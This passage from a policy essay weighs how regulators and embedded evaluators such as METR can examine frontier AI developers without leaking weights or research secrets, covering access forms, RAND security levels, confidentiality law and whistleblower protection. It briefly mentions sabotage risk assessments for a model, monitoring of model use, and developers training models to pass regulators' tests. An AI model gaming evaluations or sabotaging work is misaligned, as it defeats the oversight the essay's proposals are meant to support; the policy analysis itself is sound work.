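Researchers could begin by estimating how often regulators lose secrets. They would list comparable bodies before looking for breaches, to avoid favouring those that had made the news. Sixty bodies over ten years would provide 600 years of records. If researchers found 30 serious breaches, the true rate would plausibly be between 3.4% and 7.1% per body per year. If they found six, it would be between 0.4% and 2.2%.

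In the five-developer example, a regulator with a 2% yearly risk would reduce expected losses if its rules cut each developer's risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. If the regulator's risk were 7%, its rules would have to cut each developer's risk to below about 3.2%. Because an AI regulator would attract better hackers than most agencies do, researchers should give more weight to bodies that foreign spies already target, such as those that oversee weapons and nuclear material.

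Developers are harder to study this way because there are so few of them, and many don't disclose their breaches. A government could instead hire one team of skilled hackers to attack each developer and the proposed regulator, with the same time and budget for each. The targets would hide harmless files among their real secrets, and the team would try to reach those files. If it needed 12 weeks at a typical developer but only three at the regulator, Congress should not let the regulator hold model weights. The team should repeat the attacks a year after new security rules took effect, to find out whether the rules had made developers harder to breach.

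A developer could help trace real leaks by changing each copy of a report slightly, such as by rewording one sentence, and recording who received which version. If a copy appeared on a criminal forum or in a rival's files, the changes would show whether it came from the developer, a verifier or the regulator. This method would not detect theft by spies who never reveal what they stole, so investigators would also need complete records of who had opened each file. CISA could not see clearly enough into its chemical-site system to rule out theft, and an AI regulator with the same weakness could not tell developers whether their secrets were safe.

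## How institutional design changes what can leak

A regulator can check a developer's models without taking copies of them. Examiners can work in the developer's offices, send questions to a model over the internet, or read the company's documents. The choice affects both how much examiners can learn and how much a thief could steal from them.

### Four forms of access

The staff costs in this table assume $300,000 a year for each examiner, as in the earlier examples.

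| Form of access | What examiners can discover | What can leak | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator holds a copy of the weights | What the model can do without safeguards, in tests the developer can't watch; little about how the company trains or monitors it | The weights, permanently | A data centre that can keep out foreign spies, with its own chips |
| Examiners work at the developer's site | Unreleased models, training methods, logs, monitoring and the views of staff | Research ideas and findings that examiners remember or write down | About $750,000 to $1.8 million a year per developer, for 2.5 to six examiners |
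| Examiners query the model remotely | How the model responds to tests | Test results and login keys; the developer may also see the questions | A small team and computing time |
| Examiners see documents only | What the company has written down, and whether its private and public accounts agree | The documents | A few weeks of reading per report |

Nobody can get weights back after a theft, but they are easier to guard than most secrets if they stay in one place. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights that drew on interviews with 32 experts, noted that the file is very large and that few people need to read all of it. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the data centre limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them over the network, which would give security staff time to notice. A two-megabyte report on the same model would take two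 seconds. RAND also noted that a model's architecture, its structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to remember. Examiners on site could therefore leak ideas and findings much more easily than weights.

One advantage of holding the weights is that the developer can't see the tests. When examiners query a model remotely, their questions pass through the developer's servers, so the developer could record them and train its next model to answer them. Confidential computing could protect both sides by running the model in a sealed part of a chip, where the developer can't read the questions and the examiners can't copy the weights. However, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to the machines could defeat several versions with cheap equipment.

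Remote access can also be more dangerous than an ordinary customer account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that outside testers of hacking ability use models with reduced safeguards. Someone who stole a tester's login would get the same models. Anthropic now applies its security practices to partners that run these tests on their own systems.

Reading documents is the easiest form of access, and METR has used it in several reviews. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic using internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.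 A reviewer with this access can judge whether the company removed too much, but there may be no document showing that the company never ran a particular test.

### Embedded evaluators

Some dangers arise too early for tests of a finished model to catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the Medicare break-in supports the argument, because the model involved was also still in research.

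In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. In the pledge, quoted at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

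On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get this access. It gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything behind its safety decisions because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It can show that information to evaluators and let them tell the public what they conclude.

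METR had begun its first study of this kind two months before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If each person cost $300,000 a year, the 11 weeks would cost about $160,000. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models.

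METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) noted that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

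METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, the company's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a best estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

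The difference matters because the speed of research is one of Anthropic's warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have reached that conclusion.

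Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic published the terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, close social ties to people at the company, and only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to correct Anthropic's public account is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But two and a half people can't examine much of a frontier developer's work, and Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

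OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over the developer's decisions.

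Giving six evaluators access adds little to the risk of leaks at a company where many employees can already see the same information, especially if the evaluators' notes stay on company equipment. The risk grows when one organization evaluates several competitors. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn the research secrets of two close rivals.

### One body or several

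An evaluator or regulator can limit how much one person can leak by dividing its staff between developers and restricting their access to files. In the earlier example of 100 examiners overseeing five developers, the chance that at least one examiner leaks something is about 10%, however the regulator organises its files. If every examiner can open every file, a leaker can take all five developers' secrets, but if 20 examiners work on each developer and can't open the other files, a leaker can take only one developer's secrets.

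Congress could also divide the work among several agencies. An agency that covered one danger, such as biological weapons, could compare all the developers, but a breach would expose what every model can do in that field. Assigning each agency one developer would limit a breach to that company, but would make it hard to check whether two developers' models had the same fault. A single regulator with separate teams could check this more easily, because a few senior examiners could read short summaries from every team.

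The Council on Foreign Relations analysis proposes separating standards, testing infrastructure and evaluation, mainly to limit the industry's financial influence. The separation would also reduce leaks, because only the evaluators need both the model and the findings. People who write safety standards rarely need to see a particular company's weights or research plans, and engineers who build shared testing software don't need the results. The Council suggests that an industry body such as MLCommons could build this software. The software would need careful protection, because a hidden flaw could give a spy access to every evaluator who used it.

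The US National Laboratories could host the most dangerous tests. Several already have classified computers, guarded buildings and experts on nuclear or biological weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which sets some precedent for moving weights into a laboratory. The laboratories have less of an advantage in testing for loss of control, which depends more on how a developer trains and monitors its models. They would also have to limit who could read the results, and other countries might doubt findings their own experts could not see.

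Using private verifiers spreads a developer's secrets among more organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would deal with both an annual auditor and a verifier, and the verifier could hire specialist subcontractors. The bill would hold subcontractors to the same confidentiality rules, but each would still have its own staff and computers to secure. If a developer used one auditor, one verifier and two subcontractors, four outside organisations could leak its secrets before the government received anything.

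### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report on protecting model weights defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should usually be able to stop. Its examples give a rough idea of the effort involved.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
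| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | The most capable governments, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same governments, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A regulator that held several developers' weights would need level five, since foreign governments would probably treat it as a top-priority target. RAND expected AI companies to need help from national security agencies to reach that level. OpenAI and Anthropic can reportedly stop criminals but not skilled government hackers, which puts them closer to level three. A new agency could not count on doing much better within a few years.

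A regulator that held only test results and security plans should aim for RAND's security level four. RAND designed its levels for model weights, so they are an imperfect guide for documents, which are much smaller and need to be read by more people. A separate body that wrote standards from published research could probably manage with level two. Under any arrangement, no secret should move to an organisation with weaker security than the one it came from, which would keep weights out of most government offices.

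Somebody also has to make developers and verifiers meet these levels. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It compared government-enforced standards, security conditions for selling to the government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. Only government-enforced standards were rated "high" for security, because they could bind every high-risk developer and aim to stop foreign governments. They would also cost the industry the most. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements of how many thefts each system prevented.

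One version of government-enforced standards includes inspections, quarterly risk reports and attacks by government hackers to test a company's defences. An agency that finds a weakness in a developer's network could also check its own network for the same problem, and should have to fix it by the same deadline as the developer.

### Confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and others who enforce the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and information that affects public or national security. They may request only data strictly necessary to assess risks and use their powers, and they must protect it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, which would be useful when one model causes harm in several countries.

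California exempts incident reports, developers' summaries of internal risks and certain whistleblower reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of incidents without naming the companies, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may still be able to identify them. For example, if journalists have already linked a developer to a break-in in March, a summary that mentions a March break-in identifies that developer.

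Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could require its annual auditor to read documents only on site and forbid it to copy them or take notes. The developer would have less control over its verifier, because security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on its access. The verifier rule is better, since an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare what a company wrote in January with what it wrote in June.

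The bill exempts verifiers' reports from federal public records requests. It has no similar exemption for the incident reports and summaries of internal risks that developers would send directly to the Commerce Department, though Congress could add one in a single sentence. Officials would have to limit access to staff who need the information, but if someone requested it, they would rely on the general exemptions for trade secrets and other protected information to withhold it.

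State attorneys general could choose to receive many of the same reports. That would let a state act if federal officials ignored a problem, but it would also give attackers more targets. If 20 states took part and each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one state leaking that year would be 18%. A secure reading system run by the Commerce Department would let states see the reports without keeping their own copies.

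The bill differs from the EU's rules most in its record-keeping requirements. A verifier would have to keep its unredacted reports, and the material behind them, for at least five years. With a report every six months, it would hold at least ten on each client after five years. Old reports help investigators check whether anyone missed a warning. But the developer would also have to keep copies, so the verifier could delete its own after a year if there were a reliable way to prove that the developer had not changed them.

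Security clearances would reduce the risk from insiders but make hiring harder. The government background check can take many months for the highest levels of clearance. Non-citizens generally can't get one, although many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Clearances also don't stop every leak. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, held one when he leaked classified documents in 2013. A regulator could require clearances for access to results about biological and nuclear weapons and use ordinary background checks for most other work.

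Limits on later employment are meant to protect the secrets that examiners remember. For a year after leaving, senior American bank examiners can't work for a bank they supervised. EU officials who want to take another job within two years of leaving must tell their former institution, which can forbid it if there is a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act sets no such waiting period for verifiers' staff, though the Commerce Department could include one in its conflict-of-interest rules.

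A one-year wait before departing examiners can join an AI company would suit frontier AI, because much of what they know about a model would be out of date by then. The regulator should pay them during that year to avoid deterring good candidates. If 20 of 100 examiners left each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $4 million a year. Congress would probably have to legislate the wait for private verifiers, since California, where several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

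### What secrecy costs

Rules that stop leaks can also hide mistakes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about the speed of research. The company described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers about the removals, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't check whether it supports METR's conclusions.

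Outside experts might have helped, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Other researchers could not repeat METR's study without the same access, so an honest error in it could go uncorrected for years.

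Secrecy can protect the government too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to publish final orders against a model but not the first, provisional one. The public might not learn for up to 45 days that officials had stopped a model, although congressional committees would hear within three days. A short delay makes sense if publication would tell criminals about an unfixed flaw, but less sense if officials are punishing a company for political reasons.

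Confidentiality can also frighten the people who know the most. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October and that the researchers published an open letter on 8 October.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publicly say what information they had mishandled.

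The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

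Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. According to the letter, communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. Employees who think talking to an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less, whichever account is right.

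Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employees know about a dangerous fault and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an embedded evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance falls to 40%. In practice it may fall further, since colleagues discuss the risks of speaking up and may all decide to keep quiet.

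Existing whistleblower protections don't fully solve this. California's law protects certain safety employees who report grave dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. An employee would therefore be safer making a formal accusation to a prosecutor than mentioning an early suspicion to an on-site evaluator who might be able to resolve it quickly.

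### Designs that leak less without blinding examiners

Examiners should normally work at the developer's site and leave the weights there. They need enough access to see training runs, internal use and monitoring, and should be able to take notes using equipment that stays in the building. The regulator's own offices would receive only the findings it needs to make decisions. If examiners only read documents, less could leak, but they would miss problems that nobody at the company had noticed or written down.

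Officials would still need to know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They could record a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing useful about the model, but even a small change to the weights changes the string. Officials could calculate it again on a later visit and compare the two hashes. The same method would show whether a developer had altered an old report, so verifiers could safely delete their own copies.

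There should be exceptions for tests that the developer must not see. If examiners suspect that a company is training its models to pass the tests, they could use confidential computing or briefly take a copy of the weights to a National Laboratory. The laboratory would have to keep the copy off outside networks and destroy it after the test. Officials could justify that risk for a few models, but not for a permanent collection of every developer's weights.

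The law should also treat dangerous information differently from commercially valuable information. Instructions for making a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely. A training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in 18 months, so redactions that protect only a company's lead should expire unless the company shows they are still needed. The FRONTIER Act would let federal and participating state officials challenge a redaction and require a decision within 30 days. Congress could give verifiers the same right, since they know best what the public is missing.

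A second team could repeat important studies under the same confidentiality rules. It would examine the hidden evidence without reading the first team's conclusions, and the public would learn whether the two teams agreed. Repeating METR's 11-week study would cost about another $160,000 in staff time and give a few more people access to the company's secrets, so the regulator should reserve repeat studies for findings that could determine whether a model stays in use.

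Employees need permission in law, not just in company policy, to talk to examiners. Congress could protect anyone who gives relevant information to an authorised evaluator through a secure channel, even if the company considers it confidential. The company could still dismiss an employee who sent the same material to a competitor.
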